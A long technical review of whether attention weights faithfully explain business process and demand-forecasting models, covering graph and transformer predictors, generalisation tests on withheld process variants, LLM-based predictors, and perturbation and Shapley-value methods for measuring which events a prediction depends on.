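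Apparently no one has published an independent replication of the two experiments. Wang and Damiani's *Time-Aware and Transition-Semantic Graph Neural Networks for Interpretable Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2025) cites Käppel's group for using attention weights to visualize which steps matter across traces, and it presents attention displays for its own graph neural network. In September 2026, *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* reported an intervention. At 48 high-confidence prediction positions per dataset, it replaced one attribute at a time, such as the credit score, with its value from another case and measured how far the predicted probability fell. This test makes the comparison with the original prediction that Experiment 2 left out, but it examines event attributes in a different model, not the attention weights between events.

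## Business predictors that offer attention as their explanation

Käppel and colleagues examined the attention weights of a transformer that other researchers had designed to predict accurately. Several other developers have built attention into business predictors partly to explain the output. Depending on the system, the weights apply to past events, the data fields of one event, or the days of a sales history.

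### Equal accuracy, different explanations

*Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction* (Wickramanayake, He and colleagues, 2021) presents two recurrent networks that predict the next activity from three attributes of each event: the activity, the resource and the time since the case began. The paper uses four versions of the BPIC12 loan log.

Both networks compute event attention, $\alpha$, which has one non-negative number per event and sums to 1. They also compute attribute attention, $\beta$, whose numbers lie between −1 and 1 and apply to the components of an event's attributes. The networks multiply both by the attribute vectors $v_i$ and add up the results:

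$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\beta_i \odot v_i)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. An output layer turns $c$ into a prediction. The shared version computes both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from all three attributes together. The specialised version computes $\beta$ separately for each attribute, then computes $\alpha$ from the combined results.

The shared version was more accurate on all four logs, but only by 0.02 to 0.87 percentage points. The two networks' explanations also matched early in the loan process. When predicting that staff would next fill in missing information, both networks gave most attention to the fact that "role 112", probably an automated agent, had performed the last event.

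The two versions differed in where they placed attention when the bank had sent an offer and was calling the customer. To predict that the customer would return the offer, the shared version gave most attention to the last three calls, while the specialised version gave most to the last time the bank sent an offer, along with the calls and the elapsed time. Wickramanayake and colleagues preferred the specialised explanation because it made more sense in the actual process.

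There are at least three possible reasons for the disagreement. The networks may depend on different events, in which case both explanations could be faithful. They may depend on the same events, in which case at least one explanation is wrong. Or the difference may come from how the researchers extracted the explanations. For the shared version they found the event with the largest $\alpha$ and then read off its attributes, whereas for the specialised version they looked for the largest product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose *Call customer* has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and *Make offer* has $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The first procedure picks *Call customer*, and the second picks *Make offer*, because its product is 0.27 and that of *Call customer* is 0.10.

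Masking the last offer in both networks would help separate these possibilities. Without such a test, a manager can't treat either explanation as a fact about the loan process, since both came from networks that were trained on the same log and predict about equally well.

Wickramanayake and colleagues checked their explanations against expert reports and process maps, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness. They argued that explanations taken from a model's internals are necessarily faithful to the model, but the experiments on recurrent networks contradict this. They also cited Serrano and Smith in support of using the weights for insight, although Serrano and Smith had found attention a noisy indicator of importance.

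The preferred explanation may not even be plausible. The bank makes these calls to follow up on an offer, so nearly every case at this stage should contain a sent offer. Its presence can't explain why one customer returns the offer and another doesn't, although its timing might.

Each $v_i$ contains only its own event's attributes, so the labels on the map are correct. But the networks compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the whole prefix, so an event can also affect the prediction by changing the weights on other events. The displayed product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also leaves out the output layer, which determines whether an attribute raises or lowers the probability of a given activity. RETAIN, the medical model that inspired the design, includes the output layer in its contribution formula.

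### Attention to data fields

*Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer*, a September 2026 paper from researchers at the process-mining software company Celonis, describes a model that predicts the next activity and the time until it happens. For each event, the model forms a query from the activity name and the time since the previous event. This query attends to the data fields of the event and the case, such as the resource or the applicant's credit score. The model joins the weighted sum of these fields to the activity and time, and a four-layer transformer with a causal mask then processes the sequence of events. The model therefore produces one attention map over fields and another over events.

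The Celonis researchers call the field weights a soft measure of importance. They compared them with each field's mutual information with the next activity, which measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about that activity:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is the field and $Y$ is the next activity. If they are independent, their mutual information is 0. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have good credit, and the bank makes offers to exactly those applicants. The mutual information between credit and the decision is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If the bank instead makes offers to 80% of applicants with good credit and 20% of the others, it falls to about 0.19.

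On four logs, the rank correlation between a field's average weight and its mutual information ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. This suggests that the model tends to attend to informative fields. The correlation is weak evidence about any one prediction, because mutual information comes from the log alone and would be the same for any model. The correlations also rest on few fields. BPIC12 has only five, and a random ranking of five fields reaches a correlation of at least 0.6 about one time in six. The finding that the five most informative fields on BPIC12 were all among the five most attended was unavoidable, because the log has no other fields.

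The activity name had the highest mutual information of any field, yet it received less than an equal share of the attention. The researchers attribute this to the activity also entering each event's vector directly, so the model doesn't need to collect it again. On BPIC12, a version trained only on activities and times reached 84% accuracy, compared with 86% for the full model, so the part of the model that the field map describes adds about two percentage points on that log. Someone who saw only the field map could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the activity.

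### Replacing a field value

The Celonis researchers tested the field weights more directly by changing the model's input. In one case from a log of loan offers, the model put 95% of its field attention on the credit score and predicted *Accepted* with a probability of 1.00. When they replaced only the credit score with a value from another case, this probability fell to zero and the prediction changed to *Refused*.

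For the 48 confident predictions per log, replacing one field at a time gave these results:

| Result | BPIC12 (5 fields) | Loan offers (12 fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Most-attended field was also the most damaging to replace | 94% | 83% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 20% | 8.3% |
| Average fall in probability after replacing the most-attended field | 0.79 | 0.34 |

Replacing a field with a medium weight had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that, for confident predictions on these two logs, the field with the largest weight is usually the one that matters most. The design helps explain this, because each field vector describes a single field, and fields other than the activity and time affect the prediction only through this attention step.

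Chance is a weak baseline, however. If replacing the credit score hurt predictions most at 40 of the 48 positions in the offers log, always guessing the credit score would also be right 83% of the time, without using the weights. Comparing the weights with the best fixed guess would show whether they add information about individual cases. The agreement was weaker on two logs of building permits, though still above chance. The fields contributed little in those logs, and training without them raised accuracy by 1.0 and 3.8 points.

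On BPIC12, replacing one field lowered the probability by 0.79 on average, but training without any of the fields lowered accuracy by only about two points. The full model apparently relied on information that the task mostly doesn't require, because the sequence of activities and times can largely replace it.

In the credit score example, the model receives case-level fields at every event. If the bank filled in or updated the score after its decision, the model would have received a clue to the answer. Velioglu, Göpfert and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Improved Modeling of Processes*, found such leaks when they used transformers and simpler models to predict case outcomes. In a loan log, the activity *A_Incomplete* occurred in only one of the two classes because the researchers had defined the classes by its presence. With that activity included, their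 transformer separated the classes perfectly. An explanation that highlighted it would have been faithful to the model but useless for understanding the process. The researchers detected the leaks with feature-selection methods and removed the activities before further analysis.

The evidence for the Traceformer's event map is much weaker. The Celonis researchers show a 15-event loan case in which the last layer attends to two earlier steps that finalised the application. In the three logs with long cases, 47% to 59% of the attention went to events at least four positions back. They take this as confirmation that the model uses more than the most recent events. But equal weights would put about 48% of the attention that far back, on average over the prefixes of a 20-event case, and more in longer cases. The replacement test changed only fields, so its good results do not apply to the event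 map.

### Graph-based process models

In the graph neural network that Wang and Damiani published in 2025, each event is a node linked to the next event, and nodes attend only to their neighbours. They derive that each node has one neighbour, so its normalized attention weight is always 1. The weight therefore contains no information about which event matters.

Two further versions multiply the attention score by $\exp(-\lambda\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the time from the event to the end of the case, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is a setting chosen for each log. Wang and Damiani display the result as the importance of each event. On BPIC13-I, the importance in cases of more than 55 events is concentrated on the last two or three events. Wang and Damiani present this as evidence that the model selects relevant recent events.

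Some of the extra weight on recent events is built into the model. For BPIC13-I, where $\lambda$ is 0.3, the model multiplies the oldest event's score by 0.74 and the latest event's by 1. For BPIC12, where $\lambda$ is 0.7, it multiplies the oldest event's score by only 0.50. The rest may be learned, but the paper does not test whether removing the highlighted events changes the prediction.

They also report a correlation of 0.74 between the attention weights and a score for the type of transition, such as from *Submit* to *Approve*. The formula for the weights adds this score to another term, so some correlation is automatic. On Helpdesk, the time decay lowered accuracy from 96% to 75%, so an importance map there would explain a much worse predictor.

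In *Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network*, Wang and Damiani (2026) present a model that generates a complete case instead of only the next activity. One attention map covers positions in the sequence, and another covers activities in a graph of the whole process. Wang and Damiani checked whether the second map favours transitions that the graph allows. It did on BPIC13-I, but on a log of travel expenses, most of the attention went to activities that the graph does not allow next. The model still predicted one nine-event case from that log exactly.

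Wang and Damiani conclude that attention provides broad structural information that later steps combine with other evidence. They could be right, but the number of activities might also explain both results. The travel log has 29 activities. If five of them can follow a given activity, equal weights put 83% of the attention on activities that can't. In a log with few activities, most of which can follow one another, equal weights would put most of the attention on allowed transitions.

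The final output also depends on a search for the best path through the process graph. On a loan log with 66 activities, the search replaced the model's highest-scoring activity at 47% of positions. An attention map cannot show why the search chose another activity at those positions, though it may help explain the model's original scores.

### Attention in demand forecasting

Retailers and electricity companies forecast quantities rather than activities. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a widely used model for this task. In one application, it forecasts a grocery product's sales for the next 30 days from the previous 90.

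The model has two kinds of weights. At each time step, variable-selection weights divide a total of 1 among inputs such as past sales and promotions, and are supposed to show which variables matter most. Attention weights are assigned to time steps and are supposed to show long-term patterns.

The developers recognised that weights from heads with different value vectors do not indicate importance by themselves. They therefore made all $H$ heads share the same value vectors $V$ and averaged the heads' weights $A_h$, so that the output before a final matrix is

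$$\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h\Big)V$$

If two ordinary attention heads both give last Saturday a weight of 0.60, their outputs may still cancel out, because each head has its own value vectors. This can't happen when the heads share value vectors, so one averaged attention map correctly describes how the values are mixed. The model also uses only one attention layer to keep it interpretable.

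This solves the problem of comparing heads. But a recurrent network still mixes information from different days before the attention layer, a skip connection bypasses the attention block, and the value vectors can differ in length.

In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) checked the variable weights on artificial electricity data. They generated the demand from a known formula involving the time of day, the day of the week, holidays and other variables, and added two noise variables that had no effect. They calculated the true importances with SHAP, a method that averages how much a prediction changes when a variable is added to different subsets of the others.

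The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast this series as accurately as an ordinary transformer. It produces one set of variable weights for past inputs and another for future inputs, but neither set matched the true importances, and nor did any linear combination of the two. It also gave weight to the noise variables. A softmax gives every variable some weight, so only the size of those weights could be evidence against the model.

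Hertel and colleagues were promoting their own forecasting model, whose explanations came closer to the true importances. Their comparison also can't determine whether the weights were wrong about which variables the Temporal Fusion Transformer used, or whether the model did rely on variables other than the true drivers of demand. Past demand carries some of the same information as the calendar, so a model could forecast well by relying on either. Whichever explanation is right, a planner who took the weights as a ranking of what drives demand would be misled.

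They did not test attention over time. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) tested it in two other forecasting transformers. PatchTST's attention weights roughly matched the time steps that mattered, although its forecasts were poor on the artificial data. iTransformer's weights did not match the important time steps on those data, perhaps because it computes attention between variables rather than time steps.

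### Claims and checks

| System | What the attention map is said to show | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent models of Wickramanayake and colleagues | Which events and attributes influenced a prediction | Comparison with knowledge of the process |
| Traceformer, field map | How important each data field is for an event | Correlation with mutual information, and replacement of field values |
| Traceformer, event map | That the model uses older events | Share of attention by distance, without an intervention |
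| 2025 graph network of Wang and Damiani | Which events and transitions influence predictions | Summaries of the weights, without removing events |
| 2026 graph transformer of Wang and Damiani | How context and process structure shape the output | Comparison with allowed transitions |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Which variables matter and which time patterns persist | Later test of the variable weights against known importances, which they did not match |

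## Testing whether a predictor has learned the process

A process predictor can have good test accuracy and a plausible-looking attention map even if it has missed a rule of the process. Developers often cite both as evidence for their model.

Suppose every loan application at a bank has ten events. Applicants start with either *Apply online* or *Apply at branch*, and the next eight steps are the same for everyone. The last step is *Send digital contract* for online applicants and *Print contract* for branch applicants. If 70% apply online, a model whose predictions don't depend on the first event can always predict *Send digital contract* at the end and be right in 70% of cases. It gets the other eight predictions in each case right, so its overall accuracy is 8.7 out of 9, or 96.7%. Its attention map may still show a weight of 0.60 on the first event, for example because the two possible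 first events have the same value vector.

Checking the last step for branch applicants alone would expose this model, since it is wrong every time. But even 100% accuracy on the last step is not enough. Suppose the eight middle steps can happen in different orders, and the log contains only some of them. A model could memorise complete sequences and, for an unfamiliar order, fall back on the more common contract:

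| Model | Last step, familiar orders | Last step, new orders | Possible weight on the first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first event | 70% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Has memorised whole sequences | 100% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Has learned the rule | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |

Only the new orders distinguish memorising from learning. The attention weight doesn't help, since it could be low in all three models, as the bracket models with equal weights showed.

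### Withholding variants from training

In 2017, Evermann and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next activity. In *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (2025), Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues credit that work with the idea that such a network forms an implicit representation of the process. If it does, it should be able to handle cases that follow the process but are missing from the log.

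Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022), in *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?*, tested this on artificial processes, for which they knew every permitted sequence, or variant. They had tried the method on a smaller scale in *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022). The test has five steps:

1. Generate a log with an average of 100 cases per variant.
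2. Remove all cases of one variant.
3. Train an LSTM on the remaining cases to predict the next activity.
4. Use the network to generate a new log of the original size. Each activity is a random draw from the predicted probabilities, and the network receives the growing sequence as its next prefix.
5. Count how often the withheld variant appears.

They repeated this for every variant. The generalisation score is

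$$G = \sum_{v \in Te} \frac{\min\big(\text{Occ}(v,Sim),\ \text{Occ}(v,Te)\big)}{|Te|}$$

where $Te$ contains the withheld cases, $Sim$ is the generated log and Occ counts the cases of a variant. If the withheld variant had 100 cases and the network generates it 80 times, the score is 0.80. A similar score, precision, measures how much of the generated log matches the complete original. With equally likely variants, even a perfect copy of the process would average only about 0.96 on both scores, because random draws produce some variants fewer than 100 times.

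Peeperkorn and colleagues compared two training set-ups. The first, chosen for its accuracy in predicting the next activity, used neither dropout (switching off random units during training) nor penalties on large parameters. The second used both to discourage memorising.

| Artificial process | Variants | Generalisation, set-up chosen for accuracy | Generalisation, with dropout and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
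| Five steps in any order | 120 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Seven independent choices | 128 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Eight choices, the first determines the last | 128 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Three choices between one step, another or both | 64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Two parallel sequences of four and five steps | 126 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Three loops | 27 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Precision was between 0.85 and 0.95 throughout. On eleven randomly generated processes, generalisation ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 with the set-up chosen for accuracy and from 0.58 to 0.79 with the other set-up. Generalisation fell sharply when the researchers withheld more variants, which is a concern because real logs are rarely complete.

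Stronger measures against memorising slightly lowered accuracy on average, so a developer who picks the most accurate network may pick one that memorises. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the better set-up by checking withheld variants of the first process in the table. A developer with only a real log can't do this check.

### A planted long-range dependency

In the process with eight choices, as in the loan example, the first choice determines the last. The network must have used earlier events to make the last choice, because its precision was 0.94, even though its score of 0.04 suggests that it missed this rule. The last choice has two equally common options, so a network that guessed would get about half of its generated cases wrong, and its precision could not be much above 0.5.

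The network probably failed at the seventh choice, one before the last. After the first six choices of the withheld variant, the training log contains only one option for the seventh, because the researchers removed the other. A network that fits the log closely gives the missing option a probability near zero, so it almost never reaches the last choice. The score of 0.04 is therefore evidence that the network memorised paths, but it is little evidence of whether the network learned the rule that links the first choice to the last.

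The score of 0.92 is good evidence that the other network learned the rule. To generate the withheld variant, it had to produce the right ending after a seven-choice sequence that never occurred in training. It did this almost as often as a perfect copy of the process would.

For the process with seven independent choices, the score was 0.80 even without measures against memorising. But the network received only the latest six events of that process, so it could not memorise complete paths, whereas it received up to 18 events of the process with the planted rule. This difference makes the comparison between the two processes less informative.

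Any model is also limited in what it can infer from a missing sequence. Eight choices with two options each give 256 combinations. The planted rule forbids 128 of them, and the researchers removed one more that the process allows. The log does not show which missing combinations are forbidden and which one was removed. Dropout and penalties presumably help because they favour patterns shared by many cases over an exception for a single path. In a real bank, the combination might be missing because policy forbids it, and a model that generated it would then be wrong.

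The main reason to use synthetic logs is that the researcher knows their rules. To test for a long-range dependency, an analyst can simulate a process with two equally common routes in which the first event determines the last, so that a model that ignores the first event gets only 50% accuracy on the last step. The test should measure accuracy on the last step separately and use middle sequences that were not in the training data. This tests the rule directly, without requiring the model to generate a whole case with the right frequency.

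Pfeiffer and colleagues describe two related results. In a 2024 follow-up, Peeperkorn's group improved generalisation by changing how they selected validation data, but parallel steps and long-term dependencies remained difficult. Gerlach and colleagues (2022) found that their model could generate valid new variants, but its input included event data besides the activity names.

Peeperkorn and colleagues' scores are for LSTMs and don't apply directly to transformers. In a transformer, attention gives the last position direct access to the first event, which may make a long-range rule easier to learn. It also provides all the information needed to memorise a complete path.

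### The same prefixes in training and test data

Test accuracy is especially weak evidence of learning when the test repeats the training data. Pfeiffer and colleagues measured this overlap on five logs, including Helpdesk, BPIC12 and the BPIC13 incident log. They split the cases into 80% for training and 20% for testing, either at random or by date. Around 80% or more of the test prefixes had exactly the same activities as a training prefix, and on Helpdesk almost all did.

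This happens because processes repeat and different cases share prefixes. Two ten-event cases that differ only in their last event share all nine prefixes. Käppel and colleagues also split their cases at random, and three of their eight logs were among these five, so their F1 scores give little information about performance on unfamiliar prefixes.

Even after a familiar prefix, the next activity can be hard to predict, because the same prefix can continue in different ways. If ten test cases share a prefix and seven continue with *Make offer* and three with *Reject*, no model that receives only the activity names can get more than seven right. Pfeiffer and colleagues calculated this accuracy limit for each log by always predicting the most common continuation of each prefix in the test data. On Helpdesk, the limit was below 80%. On many of the logs, a model that counted what followed the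 last two activities was almost as accurate as a neural network that received all the event data.

The limit is approximate. When a prefix occurs once in the test data, its single continuation is also the most common one, so the calculation counts it as perfectly predictable. Rare prefixes therefore make the limit too high. But a model that also receives loan amounts or credit scores could exceed it.

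Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend adding cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. If two steps are equally likely to come next, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 describes the process correctly, but its accuracy is about 50% and its cross-entropy is 0.69. In the loan example, a model that always gives the two contracts probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has a cross-entropy of 0.61 on the last step. A model that learned the rule would have a cross-entropy close to zero, but an analyst who doesn't know the rule has no reason to think 0.61 is too high.

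### Nine kinds of unfamiliar prefix

Pfeiffer and colleagues define generalisation as predicting correct continuations of prefixes that did not occur in training. They distinguish nine situations and build artificial logs for each. The table gives test accuracy on the simpler version of each log for an LSTM that receives only activity names and for MPPN, a convolutional network that also receives resources, prices and timestamps.

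| What is new in the prefix | LSTM, names only | MPPN, all event data |
|---|---|---|
| Order of parallel steps, predicting after them | 100% | 100% |
| Order of parallel steps, predicting among them | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Number of repetitions, predicting after the loop | 100% | 100% |
| Number of repetitions, predicting whether the loop continues | 93.5% | 82.9% |
| An activity absent from training | 85.7% | 84.2% |
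| Combination of activity and resource | 88.1% | 97.4% |
| Combination of activity and price | 61.3% | 96.2% |
| A resource absent from training | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| A price absent from training | 55.3% | 90.9% |

They conclude that the models generalise well in almost all situations. For parallel steps, the low accuracy is misleading because several continuations are valid. When four of the five parallel steps had occurred in a new order, the LSTM gave the remaining step a probability of 0.97, because it had learned to track which steps were missing.

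The two rows with perfect scores are weaker evidence because a predictor can recognise the end of the parallel block by counting events, and the end of the loop from the last activity alone. None of the nine situations includes a planted rule like the one in the loan example, in which one distant event determines the outcome.

The models were less accurate when several things were new at once. With new activities, resources and prices in the same prefixes, MPPN's accuracy fell from 97.6% in training to 57.0%. On BPIC12, where the models were trained on the earlier half of the cases and tested on the later half, MPPN's accuracy was 83.1% on all test prefixes and 72.2% on unfamiliar ones, while the LSTM's was 84.6% and 81.5%. The LSTM's smaller drop is encouraging, although an unfamiliar prefix may differ from a familiar one by a single repeated call and end with the same few activities.

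Peeperkorn's and Pfeiffer's results can both be right, because the two tests use different prefixes. A network that memorises fails at a familiar prefix when one of its valid continuations is missing from the training log, and Pfeiffer and colleagues tested only unfamiliar prefixes. They suggest instead that Peeperkorn's networks had trouble generating sequences rather than predicting steps. That can't fully explain the difference, because the networks generated each case by predicting one step at a time.

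### What activity names cannot teach

In the artificial logs with prices, the price at one event decides which of two activities comes next. The LSTM does not receive the price, and its cross-entropy on this decision was 0.70, about the same as for a coin toss. More data or a larger network would not help, because the same activity names precede both outcomes.

A high score can easily hide guessing. In the rows about resources, the LSTM reached about 88% accuracy, measured over the price decision and the steps after it. A model that predicted three later steps correctly and guessed the price decision by coin toss would average (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 87.5%.

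A model trained on a bank's log of activity names can learn how often *Make offer* follows *Review file*, but not which applicants qualify. Käppel and colleagues found that explanations hardly changed between dissimilar prefixes, and they attributed this to the same limitation.

### Transformers and language models

*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* compares transformers and language models of up to 4 billion parameters with a baseline that predicts the activity that most often follows the current one. On average, the language models beat the baseline on only two of seven logs, BPIC12 and BPIC17. In the ten-step loan example, the baseline would reach 96.7% accuracy without using the first event. Similar accuracy from a transformer is therefore no evidence that it has learned more than the baseline, although it may have learned much more.

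Small transformers trained from scratch did best on several logs, and pretraining on ordinary text brought no consistent benefit. But the researchers had replaced the language models' vocabulary, so each activity name was a new symbol without its usual meaning. The models therefore could not connect the names to what they had learned about loans in pretraining.

In *An Innovative Next Activity Prediction Using Process Entropy and Dynamic Attribute-Wise-Transformer*, Zare, Abbasi and colleagues (2025) present a transformer that receives the whole prefix and all event data, and say that it captures long-range dependencies. The transformer did best on logs with high entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next activity is. The other event data could also have helped, so this result does not establish that distant events were the reason. Their entropy measure considers only the current activity,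 so at the last step of the loan example it would be 0.88 bits, even though the first event removes all the uncertainty.

Other language-model predictors do receive the names as words, so they may be recalling something from pretraining rather than learning from the log. In *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs*, Padella, de Leoni and Dumas (2026) put 100 finished cases in a prompt for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it to predict a running case's total duration and whether a certain activity would occur, rather than the next activity. They then replaced the names with four-character codes. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, also learned from 100 cases.

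| Log | Error in duration, names → codes (minutes) | F1 for the activity, names → codes | F1, CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications (BPIC12) | 6,508 → 9,246 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Bank account closures | 2,265 → 3,880 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Hospital emergency department | 115 → 2,077 | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.90 |

With codes in place of names, the model still predicted the activity better than CatBoost on the two bank logs, so it must have learned something from the examples in the prompt. Its errors were higher than with the names, which suggests that it also used their meaning. The model is unlikely to have recalled the hospital log, which is unpublished. It could have recalled BPIC12, which is public and is identified in the prompt that Padella and colleagues print.

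The hospital effect is suspiciously large. CatBoost's error in predicting duration on that log was only 259 minutes, so losing the meaning of the names should not have raised the language model's error to 2,077. By Padella and colleagues' definition, the codes also replaced the values of case attributes, which would include patients' ages, so the model may have lost useful numbers as well as familiar words.

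In *Enhancing next activity prediction in process mining with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Casciani, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) search the log for similar past cases and add them to a language model's prompt. They report competitive results for next-activity prediction, but weaknesses when activities interleave or the process changes over time. When most test prefixes also occur in past cases, the model may only have to copy the next activity from a retrieved case. Removing matching prefixes from the searchable cases would show how well the model predicts without them.

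## Measuring which events a prediction depends on

Testing a model on unfamiliar cases can show that it has learned a rule, but not which events a particular prediction depended on. To find that out, an analyst can change the prefix and record any change in the prediction. Most methods of this kind use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work for transformers, recurrent networks and decision trees.

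### Deleting one event

The simplest method is the leave-one-out test that Jain and Wallace used for words. The analyst runs the model on the full prefix, deletes one event and runs the model again. The event's score is the drop in the predicted probability. If deleting *Check credit* lowers the probability of *Make offer* from 0.80 to 0.30, the score is 0.50. If the probability rises, the score is negative, which means the event had made the model predict an offer with lower probability. Scoring every event in a 20-event prefix takes only 21 predictions.

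The score depends on how the analyst deletes an event. If the analyst removes the second of five events and closes the gap, the third event moves into second place, and the prediction of a model that relies on positions may change because of that move rather than the missing event. Filling the gap with a padding symbol, as in Käppel and colleagues' masking test, keeps the positions but creates an unfamiliar input.

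*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains that a model's response to such unfamiliar inputs partly reflects its random starting values, because training has not taught it how to respond to them. Two models that learned the same thing from the log could therefore give different scores. Hase and colleagues propose a change to training that reduces the problem. They also compared five ways of removing parts of an input and found that some produce less familiar inputs than others.

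### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An explanation often highlights several events, and an analyst can test them as a group. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two measures for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for input $x$, $r$ the highlighted items and $x \setminus r$ everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

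Suppose an explanation highlights *Check credit* and *Receive documents*. Deleting both lowers the probability of *Make offer* from 0.80 to 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only these two lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. To score a ranking instead of a fixed selection, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results.

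One test of attention weights used networks that placed a recurrent layer and one attention layer on top of BERT. Across five datasets, removing the words with the largest weights lowered the predicted probability by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for random words. Removing words chosen by LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of the input, lowered it by 0.19 to 0.44. LIME had an advantage because it is built from the effects of altering inputs, but attention also beat random choice by less than 0.01 on three of the five datasets.

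The attention weights did better at matching the words that people had marked as evidence. Of the four rankings, they matched those words most closely on five of the benchmark's seven datasets, so they were again more plausible than faithful.

A developer can also manipulate the two measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when words are missing from an input and changes the model's output accordingly. On a set of medical articles, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score on intact articles stayed at 58.2. The same procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. An auditor who receives only these scores from a developer therefore has weak evidence about the explanations.

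### When two events carry the same information

Deleting one event at a time fails when another event can replace the deleted one. Suppose the model gives *Make offer* a probability of 0.9 if the case contains either *Check credit* or *Receive documents*, and 0.2 if both are missing. When the case contains both, deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both events score zero, although the prediction depends on having at least one of them. Deleting both reveals this dependence, with a comprehensiveness of 0.7, but an analyst has to know which pair to try.

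Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the false zeros. To calculate them, the analyst adds the events to an empty prefix one at a time, records how much each event changes the predicted probability, and averages each event's changes over all possible orders. Adding *Check credit* first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.7. Adding it second contributes 0, because *Receive documents* has already raised the probability to 0.9. The average is (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35. The same calculation gives *Receive documents* 0.35, so the two values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

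Shapley values hide something else, however. The last column below describes a model that needs both events.

| | Either event suffices | Both events are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither event | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability with one event | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability with both events | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score of each event when deleted alone | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each event | 0.35 | 0.35 |

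The Shapley values are identical, although one model would still predict an offer if the documents were missing and the other would not. Running both tests distinguishes the two models.

For $n$ events, with $v(S)$ the prediction when only the events in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of event $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

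An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of events, or over a million predictions for 20 events. Programs such as KernelSHAP use only a sample of the subsets and estimate the values by weighted regression.

Galanti, Coma-Puig and colleagues were among the first to use Shapley values for business processes, in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2020). They explained an LSTM's forecasts of remaining time, cost and whether certain activities would occur. They rejected attention partly because it has to be built into a network and partly because of the results of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith. Their explanations for an Italian financial institution agreed with its analysts' views, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

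### What it means for an event to be absent

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate $v(S)$, and most models can't run with events missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version, which fills the gaps with values from other cases regardless of which events are present, from a conditional version, which uses only values that occur together with the events that are present. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, and events in a business process rarely are.

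Suppose a model gives *Make offer* a probability of 0.9 when the prefix contains *Check credit* and 0.2 otherwise, whether or not *Receive documents* is present. In the log, half the cases contain both *Check credit* and *Receive documents*, and half contain neither.

| Events known to be present | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Check credit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
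| Receive documents | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The marginal version gives *Check credit* a Shapley value of 0.35 and *Receive documents* zero, which correctly describes the model. But to compute these values, it runs the model on prefixes with documents and no credit check, which never occur in the log. The conditional version uses only prefixes that occur in the log, but it gives both events 0.175, even though the model does not use *Receive documents*. An analyst who wants to know what the model uses should prefer the marginal version, despite its unrealistic prefixes.

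Choices like this one help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Keeping changes within the rules of the process

Deleting an event can easily create a prefix that the process does not allow. If the bank always checks credit before reviewing a file, deleting the credit check can leave a prefix that goes straight from *Submit application* to *Review file*, which cannot occur in a real case. A large change in the prediction may then mean that the event mattered, or only that the model responds erratically to impossible prefixes.

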